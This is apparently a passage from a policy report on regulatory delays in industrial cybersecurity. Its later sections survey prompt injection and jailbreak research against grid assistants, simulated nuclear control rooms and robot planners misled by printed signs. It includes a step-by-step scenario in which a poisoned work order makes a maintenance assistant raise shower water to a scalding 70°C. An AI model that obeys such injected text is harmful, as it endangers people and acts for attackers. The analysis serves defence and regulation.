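Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the builder would also have to report a flaw in its remote-access software if it learned that criminals were exploiting it, even if they only copied the bakery's production data. The act's design and update requirements would not yet apply to this cell, but they would apply to an identical one sold in January 2028. The builder of that later cell would have to supply security patches and make sure they did not interfere with the safety functions. Industrial machines often last 20 years or more, so the builder could stop supplying patches long before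 the robot is retired.

If the bakery later modified its cell in a way the builder had not planned, it could take on the manufacturer's duties. This would happen if the change created a new hazard or increased an existing risk, and the cell needed, as a result, new guards, for example, that required changes to its safety controls.

### The five dates

This section covers attacks that manipulate industrial machinery through its digital controls. As in the pipeline case, the Aurora video counts as the first demonstration, and Stuxnet, dated from its discovery in 2010, as the first disruption. If only attacks on safety systems counted, the intervals measured from first demonstration and from first disruption would both start with Triton in 2017.

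The Commission's 2026 guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act counts here as the first guidance. In April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guide to the Machinery Regulation. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published recommendations on industrial control systems in 2011, but these are not counted because ENISA does not regulate machinery. Including them would shorten the time from demonstration to first guidance to about four years.

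To count as the first binding rule, a rule must require protection of the machines themselves. This excludes the 2026 reporting duties. It also excludes the EU's security requirements for wireless equipment, in force since August 2025, because they concern networks, personal data and fraud rather than physical safety.

| Event | Date | Time from demonstration | Time from disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
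| First public demonstration: Aurora video | Late September 2007 | – | – |
| First disruption: Stuxnet | 2010 | About 3 years | – |
| First guidance: Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act | July 2026 | 18.8 years | About 16 years |
| First binding rule in force: Machinery Regulation | Open case; due on 20 January 2027 | More than 19 years | More than 16 years |
| First documented enforcement | Open case | More than 19 years | More than 16 years |

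## How long the cases took, and why

The six cases give nine sets of dates, because three of the cases cover two industries or two sets of rules. North American power companies had a binding security rule about six months after the Aurora video showed that commands alone could destroy a generator. The EU's Machinery Regulation will take effect more than 19 years after the video.

### The dates side by side

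Figures in brackets are years since the first public demonstration. "Open" means that the step had not happened by early December 2026.

| Case | Demonstration | Disruption | Guidance | Binding rule in force | Enforcement | Disruption to binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | March 2008 | May 2017 | October 2014 (6.6) | March 2023 (15.0) | July 2025 (17.4) | 5.9 years |
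| Cars, United States | May 2010 | None | October 2016 (6.4) | Open (16.5+) | July 2015 (5.2) | – |
| Cars, UN rules in the EU | May 2010 | None | 2017 (about 7) | July 2022 (12.1) | Open (16.5+) | – |
| North American grid | September 2007 | December 2015 | October 2007 (under 0.1) | April 2008 (0.5) | 2010 (about 3) | Rule came 7.7 years earlier |
| US pipelines | September 2007 | May 2021 | April 2011 (3.5) | July 2021 (13.8) | Open (19+) | 11 weeks |
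| US water systems | Early 2000 | Early 2000 | About 2003 (about 3) | Open (26+) | Open (26+) | Open (26+ years) |
| US nuclear plants | August 2003 | None | September 2003 (under 0.1) | February 2002, by order (1.5 years before); May 2009, by regulation (5.8) | Open (23+) | – |
| Aircraft | None | None | 2014 | Early 2008, Boeing 787 only; general rule July 2020 in Europe, open in the US | 2025 | – |
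| EU machinery | September 2007 | 2010 | July 2026 (18.8) | Open (19+), due January 2027 | Open (19+) | Open (16+ years) |

How long the pipeline response took depends on the starting point. TSA issued its first order 20 days after Colonial found the ransomware, and its first mandatory protections took effect 11 weeks after the discovery. No other regulator in the table responded to a disruption that quickly. But when those protections took effect, 13.8 years had passed since the demonstration, only about a year less than for US medical devices.

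Guidance usually came much sooner than binding rules. All nine cases have guidance, which took a median of about five years in the eight cases with a public demonstration. Three of those eight still have no binding rule in force.

Small errors in the dates make little difference. For example, *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, 2008) was presented at a conference two months after the attack was announced. Counting from the conference would shorten the medical device case from 15.0 years to 14.9. The choice of what counts as a rule matters more, as the two nuclear dates show.

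### Estimating a typical delay

In the four finished cases, a binding rule took effect 0.5, 12.1, 13.8 and 15.0 years after a demonstration, an average of 10.4 years. This average leaves out the three unfinished cases, which have lasted longest. If all three got a binding rule tomorrow, the average for all seven would be at least 14.7 years.

The Kaplan–Meier method includes open cases without requiring a guess about when they will end. Medical researchers use it to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Here, a case counts as waiting until it gets a binding rule or the observations stop. Each time a rule takes effect, the calculation multiplies the share of waiting cases that did not get one by the shares from all earlier steps.

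The calculation can use seven cases. It leaves out aircraft, because there was no demonstration to count the wait from, and the nuclear case, because the NRC's first order came before the demonstration.

| Years since demonstration | Cases waiting just before | Case that got a rule | Share that kept waiting | Estimated share still without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | Grid | 6/7 | 86% |
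| 12.1 | 6 | Cars, UN rules | 5/6 | 71% |
| 13.8 | 5 | Pipelines | 4/5 | 57% |
| 15.0 | 4 | US medical devices | 3/4 | 43% |

The median delay is 15.0 years, because that is when the estimated share first falls below half.

So far the method gives the same answer as a simple count, three open cases out of seven (43 per cent), because every open case has already lasted longer than the slowest finished one. The two answers will differ from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation takes effect, 19.3 years after the demonstration. Only machinery and water systems will have waited that long, and machinery will then get its rule, so the estimate will halve to 21 per cent. A simple count would give two out of seven, or 29 per cent, but only by counting US cars as still having no rule 19.3 years after their own demonstration, which nobody can know yet.

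One new law can therefore halve the estimate, which shows how little data there is. The usual margin-of-error formula gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 6 to 80 per cent around the figure of 43 per cent. That range is too narrow because the formula treats the cases as independent, but three of them are counted from the Aurora video and two more from a single experiment on a car. The sample isn't random either. Cases where a regulator ignored a little-known demonstration are easy to miss, so typical delays could be longer than these.

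Other definitions change the median only slightly. Adding nuclear plants, at 5.8 years, lowers it to 13.8 years. Leaving them out but counting duties to assess security, such as the one in the 2002 water law, gives 13.7 years. The cases show that binding rules have often taken more than ten years, but they aren't enough to predict how long the next one will take.

### Six possible explanations

TSA could act within weeks of the Colonial shutdown because Congress had already authorised it to issue emergency orders. But NHTSA has had the power to write a cybersecurity standard for cars all along, and hasn't used it. A shortage of staff is only part of the reason, because NHTSA can evidently finish rules that the government wants. On 3 June 2026 it published 14 final rules to remove obsolete text from its regulations, according to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear*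 (2026), though deleting old text is easier than writing an engineering standard.

**Visible disruption.** Pipelines are again the best example. Water systems are the clearest exception, since the attacks of July 2026 have led to no known rule or order from the EPA. The grid is a different kind of exception because its binding rule came before the disruption.

**Approval before sale.** The FAA could set a security requirement for the 787 before the plane carried any passengers, because Boeing needed its approval. The FDA also approves medical devices before they are sold, yet a binding security rule for them took 15 years. FDA reviewers had seen every application, but for years they did not ask about deliberate attacks. The approval process gives a regulator a good opportunity to ask about security, but the regulator may not think to do so.

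The grid got its rule quickly, largely because FERC already had a finished industry standard to approve when the Aurora video appeared. Car makers have had an international engineering standard, ISO/SAE 21434, since 2021, but NHTSA has not made it mandatory.

**Industry opposition.** In most of these cases, opponents changed what a rule required more than when it arrived. Pipeline operators objected strongly to TSA's second directive, but it took effect on schedule and TSA rewrote it a year later. The exception was the EPA's attempt to add cybersecurity to water inspections, which water utilities and three states stopped with a lawsuit because they could attack its weak legal basis. Similar bargaining affects voluntary advice. In its updated guidelines for cars, NHTSA cautions against using cybersecurity as an excuse to make vehicles harder to service, according to FreightWaves' *NHTSA doesn’t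 see cybersecurity as barrier to 3rd-party repairs*.

Safety rules seem to spread easily among countries that have already agreed to write them together, and much less easily to others. Japan planned to apply the UN car regulation as soon as it entered into force, according to an announcement distributed by Newsfile. The United States has not copied the regulation. It does not officially recognise UN approvals, as Automotive World's *Does the US approach to cyber security make WP.29 redundant?* noted. The FAA has also not finished its general rule for aircraft, more than six years after Europe issued one.

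Two factors together explain the timing reasonably well, though neither fits every case alone. Regulators acted quickly when they had the legal power to bind a whole industry, or at least a whole product, and a pressing reason to use it. TSA had both after the Colonial Pipeline attack, and the NRC had both after the September 2001 attacks. The FAA's reason was an aircraft design that connected passengers to the same networks as flight systems. NHTSA had the power but no attack on a moving car to respond to. The EPA had ample reason to act in 2026 but lacked the legal power.

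*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, lists several requirements for effective control besides knowledge of the risk, including technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Administrative capacity helps explain the length of the water case, which involved thousands of small utilities.

The pattern comes from these cases, so they can't also test it. Six yes-or-no explanations allow 64 combinations, and with only nine cases, an analyst who tried hard enough could make almost any account fit.

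### Does technology outrun the law?

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for a growing gap between technology and the law that governs it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects arguments about its causes and possible remedies. In his chapter, Gary Marchant argues that laws assume technology will stay as it is, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to respond when it changes. For example, Congress tied a set of clean-air duties to one ozone standard, even though the same law told the EPA to review that standard periodically. The duties no longer made sense once the standard changed.

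The grid standards had a similar weakness because they did not account for virtual machines. The FAA's rule for aircraft is still unfinished because the procedure is slow.

But fast-moving technology does not explain most of the long delays. The water attacks of 2023 and 2026 exploited basic weaknesses that specialists had understood for decades. Pipelines and water systems also use similar control equipment, yet only pipelines have a binding rule. The blog post *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) argues that the worry about regulation falling behind technology rests partly on technological determinism, the view that technology acts on society as an outside force. The objection has some merit here, because much of the difference between pipelines and water came from what Congress had authorised each agency to do.

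Regulators can also write rules that are easier to keep current. Marchant's suggestions include rules that expire and rules that set principles instead of detailed instructions. TSA's pipeline directives have used versions of both. UNECE kept revising its car regulation, and the third supplement took effect in January 2025, four years after the original. The pacing problem therefore describes the difficulty of updating old rules better than it describes the long wait for a first rule.

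### What disasters do

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden event that draws attention to a problem. Birkland (2018) argues that John Kingdon's original account was too broad. The narrower definition covers sudden, unpredictable events that push everything else off the agenda. Such events give advocates more effective arguments. Birkland is less certain that they also lead governments to adopt policies sooner.

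The cases justify that caution. The Colonial shutdown fits the theory well, but the water attacks of 2026 were also sudden and frightening, and they led mainly to assistance and proposals. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* emphasises that advocates use stories about an event to promote particular ways to prevent the next one. After the water attacks, legislators heard two competing stories, one about weak regulation and the other about scarce resources. After the Colonial shutdown, TSA did not have to wait for Congress to settle such an argument. The water attacks could still lead to a statute, since they happened only about four months ago.

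Disasters also had a delayed effect, which we miss if we start counting at the first cyberattack. Several regulators used powers created in response to events unrelated to hacking. FERC gained the power to enforce grid standards because of the 2003 blackout, and TSA was created because of the attacks of September 2001. A disaster can therefore speed up the response to a different danger, if the new power is broad enough to cover it.

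### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described another reason for delay in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about the effects and be able to change the technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough to justify changing it. By the time the harm is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car, which engineers could easily have redesigned in 1908, when nobody could foresee its effect on air quality.

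The Collingridge dilemma differs from the pacing problem in an important way, although Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats it as a restatement of that problem. In 1908, a legislature that could pass laws overnight would have solved the pacing problem, but it still would not have known what to require.

The cases support the second half of the dilemma. Hospitals still use pumps that no software update can fix, and GM needed almost five years to repair OnStar. The first half fits less well, because a public demonstration gives regulators useful knowledge before anyone is hurt. The FDA didn't know in 2008 how often people would attack defibrillators, but it could have asked manufacturers how their devices recognised an authorised command. The FAA saw the danger in the 787's design without a demonstration.

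Collingridge's best-known remedy was to make decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and fix cheaply. Section 524B applies much the same idea to medical devices by requiring manufacturers to plan for patches before they sell a product. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that later writers have neglected some of his other remedies, such as making a system's performance less sensitive to error. Ukraine's power companies had some of this protection in 2015, because their crews could still close breakers by hand.

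Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how frequent or serious the mistakes will be. This is a good objection to making every product equally easy to change, but it is weaker where some prediction is possible, as Croy argues it is for most technologies. In its advice on patching, the FDA similarly expects shorter update cycles for devices that could do more harm.

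### From advice to enforcement

Regulators usually issue guidance first, then make a binding rule, then enforce it. Six of the nine cases are consistent with this sequence, though only medical devices and the grid have completed all three steps. Korea followed the sequence deliberately for cars, planning to put the UN provisions into a national guideline before implementing the regulation.

The exceptions are US cars, nuclear plants and aircraft. NHTSA secured the Jeep recall 15 months before it published general guidance. The NRC issued an order before it issued its notice about the Slammer worm, and the FAA set conditions for the 787 about six years before its first policy statement. All three agencies could act on a particular product or group of licence holders without first writing a general policy.

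Guidance can remain voluntary for a long time. In the cases where a binding rule followed, it took from about six months for the grid to more than ten years for pipelines. Water systems have had guidance for about 23 years and still have no binding rule to protect their controls.

A rule may also have little immediate effect when it comes into force. The UN car regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 and was applicable in 54 countries, according to *Three landmark UN vehicle regulations enter into force* (2021), a notice from CLEPA, the European car suppliers' association. But the EU did not require even new vehicle types to comply until almost 18 months later. US nuclear plants had much longer to comply fully with their 2009 regulation.

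Congress tried to move faster on medical devices by putting section 524B into effect 90 days after it became law. The FDA said this was too little time to consult the public on its policy for refusing applications, so it issued the policy without prior comment. It then gave companies six months to adapt. Applications submitted before the law took effect were exempt. The short deadline therefore shifted some of the delay to after the law took effect.

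Known penalties came later still. The Illumina settlement came 2.3 years after section 524B, though it relied on other laws, and the first grid penalties came about two years after the standards became binding. After more than five years, no penalty under the pipeline directives is publicly known. This could mean that operators comply, that TSA is lenient, or that it keeps penalties confidential. A rule can change what companies do before anyone enforces it. For example, Porsche stopped selling older models in the EU, though no regulator is known to have refused them approval.

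## How language attacks on AI differ from attacks on control systems

Most attacks that safety regulators have dealt with had a known technical remedy, even if it came late. Medtronic could have made its insulin pumps check who was sending a command, and a mobile carrier stopped long-range attacks on the Jeep by closing a port. Nobody has an equivalent remedy for language attacks. Developers have made these attacks much less likely to succeed, but they can't guarantee that a model will ignore an instruction hidden in the text it reads.

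### One stream of text

Programmers have solved a problem that looks similar. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a form asks for a surname, and the site's program pastes the answer into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does. This attack is called SQL injection. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the surname separately. The database runs only the command part, so nothing the visitor types as a surname can become a command.

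A language model has no separate place to put the surname. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly calculates how likely each possible next token is, given all the tokens so far:

P(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₖ)

The developer's instructions, the user's question and any document the system retrieves all go into the same sequence of tokens. Developers can put labels around the document and train the model to give their instructions priority. But the labels are tokens too, and training makes the model more likely to prioritize the developer's instructions but doesn't guarantee that it will.

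The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) write in *Prompt Injection 2.0* that their own company, Preamble, discovered the attack in May 2022 and reported it to OpenAI. In these early examples the attacker typed the text directly. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) recount in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that indirect injection also worked against real applications.

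In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. The article calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Filters that block known attack phrases are a weak defence because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways. The article advises that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

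This prediction about current models is unproven, and developers can already build systems that separate some instructions from data. In a design called CaMeL, a separate program enforces the sequence of steps, so untrusted text can't directly change it. According to McHugh and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test with security guarantees, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. This loss in performance is modest, but untrusted text can still supply a false value. For example, if a work order gives the wrong pressure for a pump, an assistant that relies on it will set the wrong pressure, even though the order contains no hidden instruction.

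### Tests on grid assistants and control rooms

In *Evaluating Jailbreaking Vulnerabilities in LLMs Deployed as Assistants for Smart Grid Operations*, Hammadia, Rea and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user could get an assistant to recommend breaking the grid's reliability rules. They based their scenarios on nine NERC standards for emergencies, transmission and cybersecurity, and tried three jailbreak methods on three models. The attacks succeeded 33.1 per cent of the time overall, but the rate varied widely between models, from zero for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 44 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 55 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

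All three were small models, already old when the study appeared in April 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to the assistants a power company might buy now. The attacker was also an authorised user, such as an operator. Someone who already controls the equipment gains less from bad advice than an outsider would from controlling the assistant. *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (2024) reported an earlier test closer to the outsider's case. Text was injected into the inputs that five models had to classify, and all five became much less accurate.

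*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured simulated physical consequences instead of bad advice. Five copies of a model acted as the operators of a text-based nuclear control room. An attacker, posing as someone such as a manager or an equipment supplier, sent them messages over as many as ten turns. After each message, the attacker received a summary of its effects and could adapt the next one. An attack succeeded only if the simulated plant lost one of six critical safety functions.

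When the researchers generated new attacks for each model, 23.7 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5. They also replayed 149 recorded sessions against these two models and two others. These attacks succeeded between 8.7 and 12.1 per cent of the time, and least often against Claude Haiku 4.5. The two experiments used different mixes of conditions, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, a regulator that tested products with a fixed list of attacks could underestimate the danger and rank the products in the wrong order.

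Of the 149 sessions, 50 defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues describe the failures as nearly disjoint, meaning that the models rarely failed on the same attacks. Independent failures would produce similar numbers, with about 55 sessions defeating at least one model and almost none defeating all four. Requiring several different models to agree before a system acts could therefore provide useful redundancy, but an attacker who knows about this requirement can look for text that works on all the models.

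Some of the protections in this control room were unreliable too. With the other guardrails on, adding a safety adviser cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 mini from 20.8 to 1.4 per cent, but raised it from 33.3 to 43.1 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5. In each test, the same model played both the adviser and the operators, and Claude's adviser approved many requests that GPT's rejected. Each figure comes from only 72 sessions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, a regulator approving such a safeguard would have to specify which model runs it.

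### Signs that redirect robots

A robot that uses a language model to interpret camera images can also take instructions from a printed sign. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed a table with plastic fruit, vegetables, three baskets and a note. They gave a model each photograph with a command, such as putting a fruit in the blue basket, and asked it to plan the robot's movements. The note was either a harmless greeting or one of 20 messages meant to change the plan.

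Over 5,670 trials, including those with the greeting, the attacks succeeded 27.0 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent against Qwen3-VL-32B. Messages that imitated an official instruction were among those that worked on all three models. The researchers also tried warning the model about signs, checking the plan in a separate request, and masking text in the image. All three defences substantially reduced the risk, but masking text would also prevent a robot from doing tasks that require reading, such as sorting parcels by their labels. The tests used still photographs, so no robot carried out a plan, and developers have since released newer models.

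Attackers do better when they can refine a sign. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used an automated search to choose a sign's wording, colour, size and position. One sign made a driving system proceed towards pedestrians only after the researchers changed its colours. In simulation, the highest success rates were 95.5 per cent against a drone that tracks objects, 81.8 per cent against a driving system and 72.8 per cent against a drone making an emergency landing. On a real robotic vehicle, the attack worked at least 87 per cent of the time in the best case. The attackers had no access to the model's internals, but they knew its standing instructions and could test attacks on it beforehand.

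An attack's success rate on one task may not apply to another. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested the same injected text on the same model in two simulated robot tasks, and the attack succeeded 50 per cent of the time in one and 90 per cent in the other. The simulation also let a robot slice an egg it had already broken, so it understated how much an attack could spoil the task.

### Laboratory results and real attacks

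These figures come from simulations, photographs and supervised experiments. Attackers have also used prompt injection outside the laboratory, but most known examples involve information rather than physical systems. McHugh and colleagues describe researchers who hid instructions in their academic papers so that AI reviewers would recommend the papers.

None of these studies documents a language attack that injured someone or damaged equipment outside a test. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) mention fatal crashes and near-injuries involving AI-controlled machines, but they attribute these to errors, such as missed obstacles or misinterpreted instructions, rather than to attackers. As with medical devices, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no harmful attack has happened, especially since an attacker who uses a sign can remove it afterwards.

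### Why a low success rate may not be enough

The newest models resist prompt injection better than the ones in most of these studies. Anthropic publishes a system card describing its tests with each Claude release. Its June 2026 card reports that attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5, down from 2.09 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). The attackers adapted their methods and had 200 attempts at each scenario. The same card reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside company's prompt injection test. In September, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 described it as the company's most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection. These tests didn't involve industrial equipment, so a plant assistant could do better or worse.

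A rate below 1 per cent may still be too high if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1 per cent and n = 300, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If Anthropic's figures applied to each attempt independently, an attacker would need about 142 attempts for a 95 per cent chance at the older rate and about 730 at the newer one. That is a real improvement if each attempt costs money or might alert someone, but it does little to stop an attacker who can send thousands of emails unnoticed.

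Attempts are often not independent, and the true chance can then be higher or lower than the formula gives:

- **Repeated text.** Sending the same message 300 times to a model that gives nearly the same answer each time is closer to one attempt than to 300.
- **Uneven targets.** If 1 per cent of assistants always fail and the rest never do, the average rate is 1 per cent, but 300 attempts on one assistant still have only a 1 per cent chance.
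- **Learning.** An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so the chance of success rises faster than the formula predicts.
- **Detection.** A company that blocks the sender after three suspicious messages keeps n small.
- **Copying.** An attack that works at one site may work at every site with the same assistant. The first success may be hard to achieve, but the rest are then likely to follow.

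A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts and what the attacker could learn between them. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study, Conley and Chang (2026) found that tests with one message ranked models differently from tests with several. They concluded that the usual single-message rate may not be enough for security decisions.

### A poisoned work order

Suppose a leisure centre uses an AI assistant for maintenance. Contractors submit work orders through a website, and each morning the assistant summarises them, schedules the jobs and makes small adjustments to the building's equipment. It can adjust the setpoint for the showers, which is the hot-water controller's target temperature. The setpoint is normally 40°C, but once a month staff lock the showers overnight and raise it to 70°C to kill bacteria in the pipes.

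An attacker with a contractor's account submits an order about a dripping tap. The description includes a passage, written to look like a note from the building manager, that calls for the higher temperature. The attack then has four steps:

1. The assistant's software combines its standing instructions, the morning's work orders and a list of available actions into one sequence of tokens.
2. The model calculates that a request to change the setpoint is a likely continuation, and produces one.
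3. The software sends the request to the hot-water controller through the assistant's own account.
4. The controller recognises the account, finds that 70°C is a permitted value, and starts heating the water.

Water at 70°C can burn skin in about a second. The attacker didn't need a stolen password or a software bug, and the controller worked as its designers intended. The attack might fail 99 times in 100, but a contractor can submit many work orders, and only one has to succeed.

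### Which older remedies help

**Patching** helps less than it did for the Jeep. The developer can train the model to resist this passage, but the attacker can reword it. An update may also change how the assistant handles ordinary work orders, so the leisure centre would need to test it again. Regular updates are still worthwhile, since attacks succeed less often against newer models.

**Parts lists** can help the leisure centre check whether it uses a model that someone has just attacked elsewhere. They are less useful here than they were for Log4j, a flawed software component that a hospital could search for in its devices, because the same jailbreak can work on many different systems (*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026). A search for every product with this kind of weakness would return every product with a language model. A more useful list would also state what text each assistant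 reads and what equipment it can change.

**Access control** fails if it checks only which account sent a command, because the assistant's account is genuine. It works much better if the assistant loses permissions when it reads text from someone who doesn't have them. David C recommends this rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, a contractor can't change the shower temperature, so the assistant couldn't either after reading a contractor's work order. However, the leisure centre bought the assistant partly to act on work orders, and the rule would limit that.

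**Network separation** would stop this attack if the assistant could receive data from the building's equipment but had no connection for sending commands back. Nuclear plants use one-way links like this. A firewall that lets work orders in and setpoint changes out would not help, because the attack uses only permitted traffic. Even with a one-way link, a misleading summary from the assistant could persuade an employee to change the temperature by hand.

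Hard-wired limits are the most dependable remedy here. A mechanical valve that never lets water above 43°C reach the showers works the same way whatever the model produces. Staff would need a key to bypass it for the monthly cleaning, and they would have to remember to turn the key back afterwards. The attackers in the Triton case could change a safety controller's program partly because someone had left its key in the wrong position.

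A recall can remove a dangerous permission, even though it can't remove the underlying weakness from the model. The supplier could disable temperature changes in every copy of the assistant while it designs a better safeguard. This would only slightly inconvenience a leisure centre, whereas disconnecting OnStar would have stopped cars from calling for help after a crash.

### Do limits on actions make the problem ordinary?

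The remedies that still work all restrict what the assistant can do, not what it can read. This suggests that language attacks may not need a new kind of safety engineering, because engineers already place reliable protection around parts that fail unpredictably. If a simple program or a valve stops every dangerous action, it doesn't matter whether a random error or a poisoned work order caused the model to fail. Kasneci and Kasneci likewise recommend letting a model propose actions while something outside it decides whether to authorise them. They would automate low-risk actions, ask a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and require independent verification for high-risk ones.

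There is some evidence that checking a model's actions from outside the model works. In *FLARE* (2026), language models proposed ways to restore power on a simulated network, using degraded data. A guard outside the models rejected 15,706 of their proposals, including 15,142 that would have been unsafe, and no unsafe action took effect. The test involved poor data rather than attackers, but a check on the physical result of an action doesn't depend on why the model proposed it. *Assured autonomy* (2025) points out that power grids already run within fixed limits on heat and voltage, with alarms and automatic protection, and argues that AI should fit into that system.

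The main reply is that many actions are harmful only in some circumstances. Heating the showers to 70°C is part of the monthly cleaning, but it is dangerous if people are in the building. A limit that allows the cleaning must therefore depend on the time, the locks and whether anyone is inside, and an attacker may be able to falsify some of that information. Ma and colleagues make the same point about robots, whose movements can be safe or dangerous depending on the surroundings. They add that a series of actions can be unsafe even if each one is safe by itself, so a guard that checks one action at a time can miss the danger.

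People may also rely on the assistant for the information they need to supervise it. If an employee must approve each temperature change but sees only the assistant's explanation, an attacker can try to influence both the proposed change and the explanation. Showing the employee the original work order would help if they have time to read it.

Backup protection may also face more demands than its designers expected. Engineers often choose a safety valve assuming that the normal controls will nearly always work and the valve will rarely have to act. An attacker who controls the assistant could push the system towards its limit every day, or wait until the valve is out for repair. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still favour hardware safeguards, because a filter that checks only text can't determine whether a movement is physically safe.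 They recommend combining these safeguards with checks on the model's plans.

The argument for limits is strong where the safe range is narrow and rarely changes, as with a shower's water temperature, but weaker where a machine is useful because it can make large changes in response to events. For example, a hospital might want an assistant to adjust an infusion pump's dose as a patient's condition changes. A fixed maximum would prevent the worst errors, but a dose that is right for one patient could kill another, and the assistant might identify the patient from notes that an attacker has altered.

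## Which rules already cover language attacks

As of December 2026, several binding rules in the EU and the United States cover language attacks, but only through general words such as "vulnerabilities" or "malicious attempts". The texts that name prompt injection or jailbreaks are mostly voluntary. A new EU ban on certain sexual images comes closest to being a binding rule that names these attacks, but it has little to do with physical safety.

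| Text | How it treats language attacks | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | General words | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent | Its explanatory text mentions circumvention of safeguards | Since 2 December 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Names jailbreaking | No, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties |
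| EU Machinery Regulation | General words | From 20 January 2027 |
| UN Regulation No. 155, for cars | General words | Yes, in countries that apply it |
| Section 524B, for US medical devices | General words | Yes |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | General words | No |
| NERC's CIP standards, for the grid | General words | Yes |
| Advice by nine agencies on AI in operational technology | Names prompt injection | No |
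| NIST's classification of attacks on AI | Names both | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | General words | Yes |
| US federal car safety standards | Leave them out | Yes, on other subjects |

If a law uses general words, legislators don't have to predict each new method of attack. But a company can argue that the law doesn't apply to a particular method, and an inspector has nothing specific to check.

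### What Article 15 requires

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its strictest duties for products apply to "high-risk" AI systems, and Article 15 requires those systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life.

The cybersecurity part is more relevant. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the protections must deal with poisoned training data, tampered components, attacks on confidentiality and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

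That last phrase probably covers indirect prompt injection, because a poisoned work order is an input designed to cause a mistake. The drafters seem to have had in mind slightly altered images that make a model mislabel what it sees, since the article calls such inputs "adversarial examples". The article also covers attempts to alter a system's outputs by exploiting a vulnerability, so a developer would have a weak case for arguing that the model made no mistake because it was trained to follow instructions.

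Jailbreaks are less clearly covered, because a control-room operator who talks an assistant out of its restrictions is an authorised user. A court might decide that permission to use a system doesn't include permission to change how it behaves, but the text doesn't settle this. The robustness part requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when people interact with them. That could help, but it seems to be about accidents.

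Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't define how much resistance to attack is "appropriate". A duty to stop every attack would have been impossible to meet, as Airbus complained about the FAA's condition for the 787. The Act leaves the details to technical standards, which are late.

### Which products count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by other EU laws, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk if the act lists its use in an annex. The listed uses include acting as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

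The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amends the AI Act, changed the definition of a safety component. The definition no longer covers systems used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or automation. It does cover any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger people's health and safety, whatever its seller calls it.

This second provision matters for language attacks because many assistants have no safety purpose. A company might sell a tool that summarises maintenance logs for a gas network and describe it as user assistance. If a hidden instruction made the tool leave a leaking valve out of a summary, people could be hurt. The tool should count as a safety component, provided that "malfunction" includes obeying an attacker. But the company is the first to judge whether the tool counts, and it may assess only how the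 tool behaves when nobody is attacking it.

### The postponement

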